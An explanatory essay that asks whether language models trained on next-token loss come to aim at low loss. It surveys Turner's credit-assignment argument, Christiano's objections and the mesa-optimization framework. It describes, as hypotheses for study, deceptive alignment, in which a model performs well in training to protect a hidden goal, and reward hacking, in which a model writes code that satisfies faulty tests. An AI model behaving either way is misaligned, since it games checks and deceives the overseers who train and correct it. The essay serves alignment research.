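# Training loss as selection pressure and as a goal: do trained predictors aim at low loss?

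## Training loss, gradient descent and what it means for a model to have a goal

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of documents, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the words that actually come next. This lowers the training loss, a single number that measures how poorly the model predicts. Researchers disagree about whether such a model ever literally has the goal of minimizing loss or predicting the next word. Some hold that training only selects computations that happen to predict well. Others think the same training could produce a model that knows it has a loss and tries to lower it. The two kinds of model might behave identically on ordinary documents but very differently elsewhere,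 which is why people concerned with AI safety have argued about the question at length.

### How a language model learns to predict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides training into three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web. Developers then train it on requests paired with suitable responses, and finally on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse. This last stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards some outputs over others. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The dispute is primarily about pretraining, though much of the evidence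 comes from reinforcement learning.

Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the loss on that token is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. It doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among "Lyon", "a", "located" and other tokens.

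The training loss is the average of these numbers over a long stretch of text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t), summed over the T positions in the text.

If a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.05 at three successive positions, its losses are 0.51, 0.11 and 3.00 nats, and the average is 1.20. Most of that comes from the third position, because this measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Over many documents, the average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens follow one another.

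Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with fresh text a very large number of times. In the Paris example, the network computes a raw score for each token just before it outputs probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the score for "Paris" is the token's predicted probability minus one, or 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so raising that score would lower the loss. For a wrong token with a probability of 0.1, the slope is +0.1, so lowering its score would lower the loss. The program carries these slopes backwards through the layers of the network until it has one for every parameter. This process is called credit assignment because it determines which parameters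 contributed to the error, so that the program can change them accordingly. The changes strengthen computations that helped to predict the token and weaken those that interfered. In this debate, "selection pressure" means the tendency of training to keep and strengthen whatever lowers the loss, whether or not the model has any notion of a loss.

During pretraining, the model always predicts the next word from the true text. Whatever probabilities it gave for the sixth word, the training program supplies the real sixth word as part of the input for predicting the seventh. The standard name for this is "teacher forcing" (Jurafsky and Martin). A poor guess therefore never changes the text that follows, and the model cannot steer a document towards sentences that are easier to predict. When a finished model writes for a user, the program instead draws a token from the model's probabilities and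 appends it to the input, so the model continues its own text. There is no loss to compute, because no correct next token exists.

The network receives tokens as input, but not the loss, and the training program changes its parameters from outside. Because the true token arrives at the next position, a model could in principle work out how well it had predicted that token, but it would have to do the calculation itself and would need some reason to do it.

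### Three claims in one phrase

With the procedure laid out, the phrase "the model minimizes loss" turns out to cover three claims of very different strength.

- Training lowers the model's loss.
- The trained model's outputs have low loss.
- The model represents its loss and acts in order to lower it.

Training is designed to lower the loss, and nobody disputes that it does. This is a claim about the training program, and it needs only a small qualification. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) formally states that pretraining "approximately" minimizes the expected loss. Gradient descent improves the model step by step, but it is not guaranteed to reach the best possible parameters.

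The claim that a well-trained model's outputs have low loss on text like its training text is an uncontroversial claim about the model, but it reveals very little about what goes on inside. For example, one can build a table by counting how often each word follows each other word in a collection of documents. No other predictor that sees only the preceding word has a lower average loss on that collection, yet the table contains nothing that represents loss and has no aims.

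Only the claim that the model represents its loss and acts to lower it is in dispute. As the table shows, this claim does not follow from the other two. They don't follow from it either, because a model might try to achieve a low loss and be bad at it. People often confuse these claims, usually by citing a model's excellent predictions as proof of what it is trying to do.

### The objective of training and the objective of the model

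The standard terms for separating these claims come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes the purpose a system was optimized for from the goal, if any, that the system itself optimizes for. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition, and a neural network may or may not.

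The base objective is the criterion used in training to select among possible models. For a language model in pretraining, it is the average cross-entropy loss. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among its own outputs ("mesa" is Greek for "below", in contrast to "meta"). A model that performs no search has no mesa-objective. Programmers write down the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that performed well.

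A toy example in the paper shows how an agent's goal can differ from the base objective. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that aims at doors and an agent that aims at red things earn the same rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent walks to a door and the second walks to the nearest red object. After training, the agent's behavior depends on the algorithm it learned, and the base objective has no further influence.

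Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve. Everything has one in a trivial sense, since even a brick can be said to have the objective of behaving exactly as it does. People who say a language model "has the goal of predicting the next token" often mean only this behavioural sense, which leaves little to argue about, because the dispute is about the objective at work inside the model.

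### What would count as a goal

Nobody can yet read an objective directly from the internals of a large network, so deciding whether a model has a goal requires another criterion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable one from reinforcement learning. It studies models whose outputs a grader scores, where the grader is an automated process that decides what earns reward. A model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all, so the paper defines reward-seeking by how the model would have behaved if it had held different beliefs about the grader. On this definition, a model is a reward-seeker to the degree that its behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader rewards.

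By the same test, a model aims at low loss if changing its beliefs about its loss would change its outputs. "Belief" here means information in the network that shapes its output, and does not imply conscious thought. Suppose a researcher could make the model believe that the scoring program counts "Lyon" as the correct token in the sentence about France, without changing its beliefs about France or the document. A model that only estimates what the document contains would still give "Paris" 0.6, while a model that aims at low loss would move its probability to "Lyon".

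Changing a model's beliefs helps show whether it aims at low loss only if the new belief changes which output would score best while the expected text stays the same. If the model came to believe that documents of this sort usually name Lyon as the capital, the expected text would change, and any competent predictor would shift towards "Lyon", whatever its motives. Some changed beliefs about the loss are also uninformative. If a model came to believe that the program doubles every loss, it should keep its probabilities as they are even if it cares only about loss, because doubling doesn't change which output scores best.

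This criterion is less demanding than the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, since it does not require the model to search through options. That seems an advantage, because Hubinger and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it is unclear whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective. A model can also meet the criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree may vary with the situation. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking relative to a specified range of inputs, so a model might track a grader in programming tasks and ignore it in ordinary conversation. Similarly, a model could aim at low loss on some inputs and not on others.

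A loss-seeker, at one end of the scale, is a model that represents its own loss and chooses outputs because it expects them to lower that loss. A data-modeller, at the other end, is a model that outputs its estimate of what text comes next and has no aim concerning its score. The contrast has a precedent in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which lists what a capable language model might turn out to be internally, including "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss", an agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy, a loose collection of heuristics, and a predictive model of the world. The last two differ greatly in sophistication, but both are data-modellers in the sense used here.

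*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a pure predictor as one that makes each output the best prediction available at that point and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a predictor would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would. An agent that aims at long-run accuracy has no such built-in restraint, though one that aims only at low loss on the present token would also have nothing to gain from rearranging the world.

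### Aims, means and self-knowledge

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves something else. Low loss could be either kind of goal. A terminal loss-seeker would want only low loss. An instrumental one would want something different and would keep its loss low as a means, perhaps because it expected gradient descent to alter its parameters if it predicted badly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and their co-authors use the term "deceptive alignment" for a case of this sort, in which a model ends up fully optimizing the base objective while its own objective stays unchanged. Both kinds of loss-seeker meet the counterfactual criterion because both would respond to new beliefs about the loss, so the criterion does not distinguish between them. Højmark and colleagues accept this limitation in their definition.

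A model can hardly act on beliefs about its loss if it doesn't know it has one. The relevant concept is situational awareness, which Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) define in *Taken out of context* by three conditions: the model knows in technical detail how developers build, train and test models like it; it can recognize which of these stages it is currently in; and its knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself. They explain the last condition with a story about the actor Brad Pitt, who wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Likewise, a model might have learned everything written about cross-entropy loss without connecting any of it to its own outputs.

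Pretraining supplies plenty of material for the technical knowledge, since the documents include papers, textbooks and code about language models. It is less clear whether it also supplies the self-locating knowledge. Berglund and colleagues judged in 2023 that base models at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had weak situational awareness at best and did not know that they were language models. They thought it plausible that larger models would acquire such knowledge in pretraining, and possible that it would improve their predictions. But a model could know that it has a loss without caring about it. For example, a data-modeller could be fully aware of its situation and still report what it expects the text to contain.

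The main views differ on whether training would make a model care about its loss. One view is that training strengthens the computations that did well and does not thereby create a desire for the score. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues this for reinforcement learning. Another view is that a sufficiently capable model that understood its own training would come to aim at low loss, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. A third is that training determines how a model behaves on the training data but not its motive for behaving that way.

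## The view that gradient descent strengthens computations without creating a desire for low loss

The best-known argument for this view concerns reinforcement learning, in which training raises a number called the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If a cleaning robot of this kind could reach the button that releases its reward, it would press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner argues, mainly from how credit assignment works, that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

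Turner's example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely to recur in similar situations. Most of those thoughts were about the world: the shop is nearby, it will be fun to see friends, the slice is close enough to bite. Reward strengthens them without adding a thought about reward. If the person had walked in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought too, because it would have helped cause the bite. After enough repetitions, the person might come to care about reward for its own sake. On Turner's account, the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be one to some small degree.

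Turner thinks that the pleasant associations of the word "reward" hide this, and suggests "cognition-updater" as a replacement. Suppose a human presses a cognition-updater button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would mainly become more disposed to press the button. Its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, which give it no reason to want that change. A short forum reply, *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?*, illustrates the point with a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. Nobody values slightly raised paws, but rewarding the dog when it briefly lifts its front paws helps it learn to stand.

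Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) describes the same process from the model's side. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts through a number of episodes, a separate program scores its actions, and gradient descent changes its parameters to make the good actions more likely. If the model were conscious, it would wake with no memories in an environment, act, fall unconscious, and wake again slightly altered, without ever receiving a reward. Ringer compares this to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command without any dog ever receiving a biscuit.

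Ringer infers from this that a model obviously won't learn the goal of getting more reward, since it doesn't see the reward. But keeping reward out of the input rules out only one way a model could come to want it. People aim at things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after death, and a model that had read about its own training could represent its reward without ever receiving it as input.

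### One training step on a prediction

Turner remarks that a similar lesson applies to loss signals, but he doesn't work it out. The sentence about the capital of France can illustrate it. Suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "located" 0.1, and the text continues with "Paris". The loss is 0.51, as before.

A fixed formula computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is again the token's probability, minus one if the token is correct, and a step of size 1 moves the logit by the same amount in the opposite direction.

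| Token | Probability before | Slope of the loss | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.600 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.741 |
| Lyon | 0.300 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.184 |
| located | 0.100 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.075 |

Adding 0.4 to the logit for "Paris" multiplies its share by e^0.4, or 1.49, raising it from 0.6 to 0.895. The same calculation gives 0.222 for "Lyon" and 0.090 for "located". Dividing each result by their total, 1.208, gives the probabilities in the last column. The probability of "Paris" is now 0.741, so the loss falls to −ln 0.741 = 0.30.

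The model never receives the loss, and in this step the training program didn't need the value 0.51 either. The program computes the slopes from the probabilities and the identity of the correct token, so it could skip computing the loss and arrive at exactly the same parameters. Developers record the loss to monitor training, and adding 100 to every value would not change the trained model.

### Which computations earn credit

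In a real network, the program adjusts the logits indirectly, by changing the parameters that produce them. In a very simple network, several components feed the logits. Each component has a level of activity that depends on the input, and a link of some strength to each token. A token's logit is the sum of each component's activity times the strength of its link to that token. The slope for each link is the slope for the token's logit multiplied by the component's activity.

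Suppose one component recalls the capital of France and has an activity of 1 on this sentence, while another matches closing brackets in computer code and has an activity of 0. The step strengthens the recall component's link to "Paris" by 0.4 and weakens its links to "Lyon" and "located" by 0.3 and 0.1. The bracket component's links don't change, because their updates are multiplied by its activity of 0. If no other component is active, these changes produce exactly the new probabilities in the table.

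Suppose the model also has a component that amounts to a desire for low loss. If the component is inactive on this training sentence, the gradient step does not strengthen it. If it is active but all its links to the tokens have a strength of zero, it has no effect on the model's predictions. Slightly changing the parameters that produce the desire would then leave the output unchanged, so their slope is zero and the step does nothing to preserve or strengthen the desire.

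The wish component is active, so the step strengthens its outgoing link to "Paris" by 0.4, just as it did for the recall component, even though the wish did not help cause the output. This seems to count against the view. But a step changes the parameters to which the output was sensitive, and these include a link from an active component even when the link's strength is zero. The common summary of credit assignment, that training strengthens whatever caused the good output, is therefore inaccurate. Turner made a closely related correction to his post in November 2022, when he withdrew the claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it as untrue in general. He also allows that credit assignment could link an idle thought about reward to an action and so create a new motive, though he regards this as only one of many directions that training might take.

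But later documents mostly undo the wish's new link. Suppose that the next document contains the sentence "The third-largest city in France is Lyon", and that the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6, "Paris" 0.3 and "located" 0.1. This step strengthens the wish's link to "Lyon" by 0.4 and weakens its link to "Paris" by 0.3, which removes most of what it gained from the first document. Over many documents, the net change in the wish's link to any token depends on the difference between the token's frequency and the average probability the model gave it. In any competent model, these soon become almost equal, and the increases and decreases then cancel. They do not cancel for the recall component, because it is active only when the text concerns the capital of France, where "Paris" is usually the next token.

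Gradient descent therefore gives lasting credit only to components that carry information about which token comes next, and a desire for low loss carries none by itself. It would need another component to work out what would lower the loss in each case. For the sentence about France, that component would have to recall that the capital is Paris, and recalling this lowers the loss even without the desire. I think this is the strongest form of the credit-assignment argument because it does not depend on any assumption about what networks can easily represent.

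The order in which a network learns may further support this view. In the comments on his post, Turner cites "gradient starvation", in which computations that already produce the right output leave little error for later ones to correct. Once recall has raised the probability of "Paris" to 0.98, the slope is −0.02, and a new computation with an activity of 1 is strengthened only a twentieth as much as it would have been at a probability of 0.6. A desire for low loss requires some concept of loss, which a network would presumably acquire long after it had learned common facts. How much this order matters in language models is uncertain, because a very large network may learn almost as if all the candidate computations had been present from the start.

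Two of Turner's other arguments do not apply to prediction, so the case there has to rest on credit assignment. The first responds to theorems proving that certain learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything, and real agents don't, just as a person who never tries cocaine never has the craving reinforced. A language model in pretraining doesn't need to try anything, because the training program supplies the correct token every time and computes a gradient for it, however low a probability the model gave it. The second argument is that an intelligent agent that cares about tidy rooms would avoid the reward button, because pressing it would erode that concern. A model in pretraining can't protect its values this way because it can't choose its documents.

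### Need not, or cannot

This debate mixes a weak claim, that training for low loss need not produce a loss-seeker, with a strong claim, that it cannot produce one. Turner's wording varies. He states that deep reinforcement-learning agents "will not" come to value reward intrinsically and primarily, but he uses "probably won't" in the heading above his main argument, and near the end he grants that reward can be an agent's target. He also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values concerning reward. Ringer's remark that the learned goal will obviously be something else is closer to the strong claim, although Ringer accepts that training could favour a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with a human overseer's reward.

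The argument does establish the weak claim. The fact that training selects for low loss does not by itself imply that the trained model wants low loss. Turner observes that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever goes along with reward, as in the maze with red doors. Turner adds that natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Ringer cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it to the left, the agent kept going right, because training had favoured "always move right" as much as "move towards the coin". Likewise, selection for low loss in pretraining is also selection for knowledge of capitals, grammar and the habits of particular authors, and this knowledge could account for all of a model's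 success.

The strong claim does not follow, because credit assignment does not depend on what a computation represents. Gradient descent strengthens a computation that represents the loss just as it strengthens one that represents France, provided that the computation improves the output. Representing the loss could improve the output. For example, suppose a model is overconfident at positions with two plausible continuations. It gives one of them a probability of 0.98, but that one is correct only 90 percent of the time, so the model's average loss there is 0.41 nats. Suppose also that a component represents how heavily the loss penalizes confident mistakes, and lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.9 for that reason. The average loss falls to 0.33 nats, and gradient descent will strengthen the component.

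A network that computed its own past losses could use them to improve its predictions. In a document written in an unfamiliar dialect, for example, training would strengthen a component that detected several bad predictions in a row and lowered the model's confidence. Such a component could track loss without aiming to reduce it, since it might only be estimating how unpredictable the document is. But if a further computation compared several possible outputs and chose the one with the lowest expected loss, and this led to better predictions, training would strengthen that computation too. The argument gives no reason why training could not strengthen a computation that involves an aim.

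None of this makes a computation directed at the loss likely. A component that lowers probabilities in doubtful cases, without representing the loss, could lower a probability from 0.98 to 0.9 just as well, and gradient descent would strengthen it just as much. Those who expect training to produce loss-seekers therefore have to explain what a computation directed at the loss would add to prediction beyond ordinary knowledge of text, or why training would favour it if it adds nothing.

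Training might favour a component that aims at low loss because such a component is useful in more documents. A component that recalls the capital of France helps in very few documents, while one that adjusts predictions to suit the scoring rule might help in nearly all of them. Turner concedes a similar point about reinforcement learning. If an agent trains on many different tasks, thoughts about reward may gain strength from all of them, while the skills particular to each task gain strength only from that one. In comparing kinds of misaligned model, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in all contexts, because training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more circumstances. Turner replies that training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That is correct, but it shows only that training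 could also produce such agents, not that it will produce them instead of agents that aim at reward.

In the discussion of Turner's post, Wei Dai described how an agent might come to seek reward. Suppose the agent receives its reward as an input. If it is curious, it notices that the number varies with its own behaviour and asks whether increasing it would be good. Even if its answer is "bad", a small change in the parameters that made "good" more likely would raise the expected reward, so there seems to be a gradient leading towards reward-seeking. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had helped to shape the post, replied that gradient descent responds only to what happens in training. If the agent never tries answering "good", the benefit never occurs in training and there is nothing to reinforce.

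Pope's reply is much weaker for prediction, since no trying is necessary. But the story has a different problem, because the change from "bad" to "good" lowers the loss only if it raises the probability of the actual next token. If a model already predicts as well as it can, resolving to predict well won't help. The resolution would have to release an ability the model wasn't using, for example by leading it to spend more of its computation on a difficult passage. We would have to study pretrained networks to find out whether they have such unused ability, since we can't deduce it from the logic of credit assignment.

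### Which models training can reach

Readers of Ringer's post raised a different difficulty, about the comparison with breeding. A dog breeder chooses among animals that already exist, whereas gradient descent alters a single network in small steps. One reader therefore objected that a model might earn a very high reward and still have no effect on training, because training could not reach it if all the models with slightly different parameters did badly. Another argued that gradient descent tends to end up in broad regions where many neighbouring models do fairly well, so it is less likely to find a solution whose slightly less competent versions fail badly.

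This objection corrects an easy mistake in reasoning about selection, which is to imagine every possible low-loss model and ask what most of them are like. It is less clear which side of the debate the objection supports. A half-formed loss-seeker that misunderstood the scoring rule might predict worse than a model that only models the data, and training would then remove it before it became competent. But the component that reduces overconfidence is useful from the start, because lowering a probability from 0.98 to 0.95 already reduces the average loss. Training may therefore be able to produce a representation of the loss, even if it cannot turn that representation into a desire for low loss.

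Other readers doubted that training is so confined. One thought that the path matters less in supervised learning, such as next-token prediction, because training uses exact gradients and a network with so many parameters nearly always has some direction in which the loss can still fall. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions determine the data on which it trains next, so early behavior can reinforce itself. Ringer accepted the distinction behind the objection. He had used "selection pressure towards a model" to mean that such a model would score highly, and he considered it an open question whether gradient descent would find it.

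### The argument over Turner's post

Some of Turner's critics thought he had said nothing new. Chris van Merwijk, who wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Evan Hubinger and others, commented that the paper already contained the basic idea. He argued that its account of deceptive alignment makes sense only if one sees training as reinforcing existing computations instead of installing an objective. Hubinger agreed that the paper explicitly stated that nobody knew how to produce an agent that really optimizes a given reward function. He liked the post and thought the idea worth explaining in new ways, but he denied that most alignment researchers had missed it.

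Turner answered that the paper encouraged the mistake by calling reward a "base objective", when reward is better understood as something that generates changes in a model. He also reported that a senior researcher had recently made the error in private correspondence, and that he was still explaining the point to people every week. Van Merwijk considered the dispute over the word "objective" purely terminological, though he did not claim that the paper had conveyed the idea well to everyone. The exchange settles little about who had the idea first, but it shows that neither side thinks training copies its objective into the model. Someone who accepts this can still think reward-seeking likely or unlikely, and Hubinger and his co-authors had always treated a model that adopts the base objective as a possible outcome.

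Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had reached a similar view some time before, but he thought that Turner stated it far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed. He disliked Turner's title because it suggests that there is only one optimization target, when what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the resulting policy (the trained agent's way of choosing actions) optimizes are separate questions. The same distinction applies to pretraining, where gradient descent optimizes for low loss but it is an open question whether the model does too. Ngo also argued that if everyone agrees that agents will come to value reward strongly as a means, it is at least plausible that some will value it as an end, unless the two sorts of value arise by very different processes.

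Steven Byrnes, who works on the relation between reinforcement learning and the brain, thought the answer depends on the algorithm, because "reinforcement learning" names a kind of problem and the methods people use to solve it are too diverse for claims about all of them. He would have confined the post to a narrower class of algorithms and changed "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily" do so. Turner had already made an exception for systems whose designers build in an explicit search for the plan with the most reward, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the post to a family of methods without such planning. A language model in pretraining has no built-in search for low loss either, so any such search it contains must have come from training. The argument supports only the weak claim, which is what Byrnes's wording expresses.

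Paul Christiano disagreed more fundamentally, arguing that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would get more reward by aiming at it directly. Turner was not persuaded. In a later retrospective, he called the post the most important he had written in 2022 but regretted not stating its lessons more plainly. He still encountered the opposing view among prominent researchers, and reported disagreeing with Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which, as Turner understood it, Bengio claimed that trained policies maximize reward by default. One commenter suspected a misunderstanding, with Bengio talking about what training aims at and Turner about what the trained policy aims at.

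Turner revised one reply that matters a good deal for language models. In 2022 he had considered the objection that an agent might think about reward early in training and have those thoughts reinforced. He answered that one might as well expect an agent that puts rubbish away in a blue room to become fixated on blue walls. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had not understood how pretraining changes this. A model that has read about reward can think about it from the start of reinforcement learning, and Turner now thinks training on human feedback may well strengthen those thoughts.

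## The view that a model that understands its training would come to aim at low loss

Turner's later concession about pretraining moved him a little towards his critics. Some researchers expect a capable model to make use of what it has read about machine learning, and they think training would then gradually produce a model that aims at whatever the training scores. Most of them have argued this about reward. Applied to pretraining, the argument has five steps:

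1. A capable predictor learns how developers train models like it, because its documents describe this, and it comes to apply the knowledge to itself.
2. It acquires general machinery for choosing means to ends, because it has to predict people who do so.
3. The rule "output what I expect to score well" applies in every context, whereas most other rules apply in only a few.
4. In some contexts, this rule leads to better outputs than the narrower rules do.
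5. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the output, so it strengthens the general rule in those contexts until the rule governs most of what the model does.

The claim about planning is probably the easiest to accept. A model can better predict the next move in a recorded chess game if it can work out which moves are good. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues point out that people pursue long-term goals, so a model that predicts human text well should contain machinery capable of pursuing such goals. The model might use this machinery only to predict people, but it might be relatively easy for gradient descent to repurpose it. The writer Gwern goes further and sees little difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning in this respect. He holds that a model becomes agentic if it is large enough and trains for long enough on text that agents produced.

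But planning on behalf of a character differs from planning for oneself. In the chess example, the search for good moves serves the player's wish to win. A model that aimed at low loss would have to do a similar search over its own outputs and pick the one with the lowest expected loss. A commenter in *How would a language model become goal directed* said that reasoning about consequences might well improve a model's predictions, but that it was a further and more speculative step to suppose that the model would take actions in order to predict well.

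*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* claims that any greedy optimization algorithm, one that always takes the step that looks best at the moment, would eventually remove every goal that distracts from the trained objective, leaving an agent that maximizes the objective at the expense of everything else. This assumes that every other goal leads to failure at some point in training, but a goal that never worsens the score creates no error for gradient descent to correct. The essay also claims that training would penalize missed opportunities to gather resources. A model in pretraining has no such opportunities, because its outputs do not affect the text that follows.

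### Christiano's case for reward

Paul Christiano's comment on Turner's post is more careful. He expects that when a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent searches for policies that earn more reward, so he usually expects it to select the reward-directed one over time. He adds that one could make the same point about small fragments of policies, so the argument doesn't require a whole agent to change its goal at once.

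For example, suppose a program grades a model's solutions to 100 coding tasks by running tests. The model can't solve 5 of the tasks, but the tests would accept a faulty solution to each of them. A model that tries to write correct code passes 95 tasks, while an equally able model that tries to satisfy the tests passes all 100. Christiano thinks that reward and task completion will differ in this way unless developers take extraordinary care to provide a perfect reward signal. Training can then favour attention to the reward on ordinary tasks, even if the agent never stumbles on an exotic action such as pressing its own reward button.

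Christiano also questioned whether Turner's reasoning proved too much. If gradient descent can't produce thoughts about reward in an agent that doesn't yet have them, it is hard to see how GPT-3 came to represent the meanings of words instead of just statistical associations between them. Turner first answered that an agent's decisions depend on the parts of the world it deals with. An agent that learns to leave a maze has to distinguish exits from walls, so training builds that distinction into it, but it has no comparable need to represent the computer register that stores its reward. When Turner later corrected his post, he cited the kind of difficulty Christiano had raised.

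That answer works only when the maze gives the agent everything it needs to earn the reward. In the coding example, a model that represents the tests gets more reward than one that represents only the task. Christiano also thinks that a model's lower loss is itself a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it over another, though he accepts that this isn't a theorem. Turner objected that this explains why an outcome should happen but not how. That is a fair criticism of a proof, but lower loss is still evidence about where training will lead, and Turner conceded that the argument from lower loss might be a good one.

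Several parts of Christiano's case carry over to pretraining. Gradient descent can build computations that did not exist at the start, can work on fragments, and needs no exploration. The claim that aiming at the score does better than doing the task is harder to carry over. In the coding example, the advantage came from faults in the tests. In pretraining, the correct token is whatever the document contains, so a data-modeller that reports its best estimate already follows the best policy for low loss. A loss-seeker with the same knowledge and computing power would give the same probabilities. It could predict better only by using knowledge that the data-modeller neglects or by using its computation more effectively.

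### Reward-tracking inside a trained network

Gwern's argument is about whether a training algorithm can produce a network that pursues reward even if nothing in the algorithm represents reward as a goal. He gives the example of a network that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the network receives no input, it learns to pull, for example, the left lever. When an experimenter moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its behavior.

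Gwern then considers a recurrent network, which carries information from one choice to the next, and supposes that it also receives its past rewards. If the levers sometimes swap during training, the network learns to detect a swap. After training, its parameters no longer change, but it still switches levers after a few failures, perhaps five. Gwern describes this network as having learned the equivalent of a Bayesian model of its environment, meaning it updates the probability of a swap as evidence comes in.

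The number of failures the network should tolerate before switching levers depends on the odds. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and that the network starts with a 1 percent probability that the levers have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely on the bad lever as on the good one. Three failures in a row raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 64:99, so the network should keep pulling the same lever. A fourth raises them to 256:99, so it should switch. Training favours a network that approximates this calculation because it gets more reward than one with a fixed preference. Gwern concludes that we can't infer from a training algorithm's simplicity that the networks it produces don't optimize for reward.

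A language model similarly adapts to a document without any change to its parameters. But the network with the levers can learn which lever is better only from its rewards, whereas a language model receives the actual tokens, which are more informative than any losses it could calculate from them. If it gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.3 and the document says "Lyon", it could learn from the loss of 1.20 nats only that its prediction was poor, but it can read the right answer from the token. Gwern's argument therefore shows that pretraining could produce an inner process with an aim that gradient descent doesn't have, but it gives much less reason to expect that aim to be low loss.

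### How much a prediction goal adds to a world model

Even if aiming at low loss doesn't improve a model's predictions, training might favour it because it is simple. An "inductive bias" is whatever makes training favour one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well, and many researchers suspect that neural networks have some bias towards simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the goal of prediction is very simple, measured roughly by how long a description it needs once the model already has a good model of the world. Every model that predicts text well needs information about people, places and events, so this information doesn't count as part of the goal. If the rest of the goal is just to minimize the cross-entropy loss, they think this "should be almost trivial to encode". A goal such as satisfying human preferences would need a much longer description,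 because it would also have to specify what human preferences are and where to find them in the model's picture of the world.

A model could come to pursue the prediction goal by any of three routes, which Hubinger and colleagues name as follows:

- Internal alignment: training writes the goal directly into the model's weights, which are its parameters.
- Corrigible alignment: the weights contain only a pointer to the goal, and the model uses its knowledge of the world to work out what the goal involves.
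- Deceptive alignment: the model has some other goal, and predicts well during training because this serves it.

A pointer might amount to "do whatever my training scores". A model with this pointer would use its knowledge of machine learning to work out that its training scores cross-entropy. This is close to what the convergence argument describes, because the model's understanding of its training determines what it aims at. Such a model would change its outputs if its beliefs about the scoring program changed, unlike a model whose weights directly encoded the goal of predicting the next word of the document. The latter would have a goal about prediction but would not be a loss-seeker.

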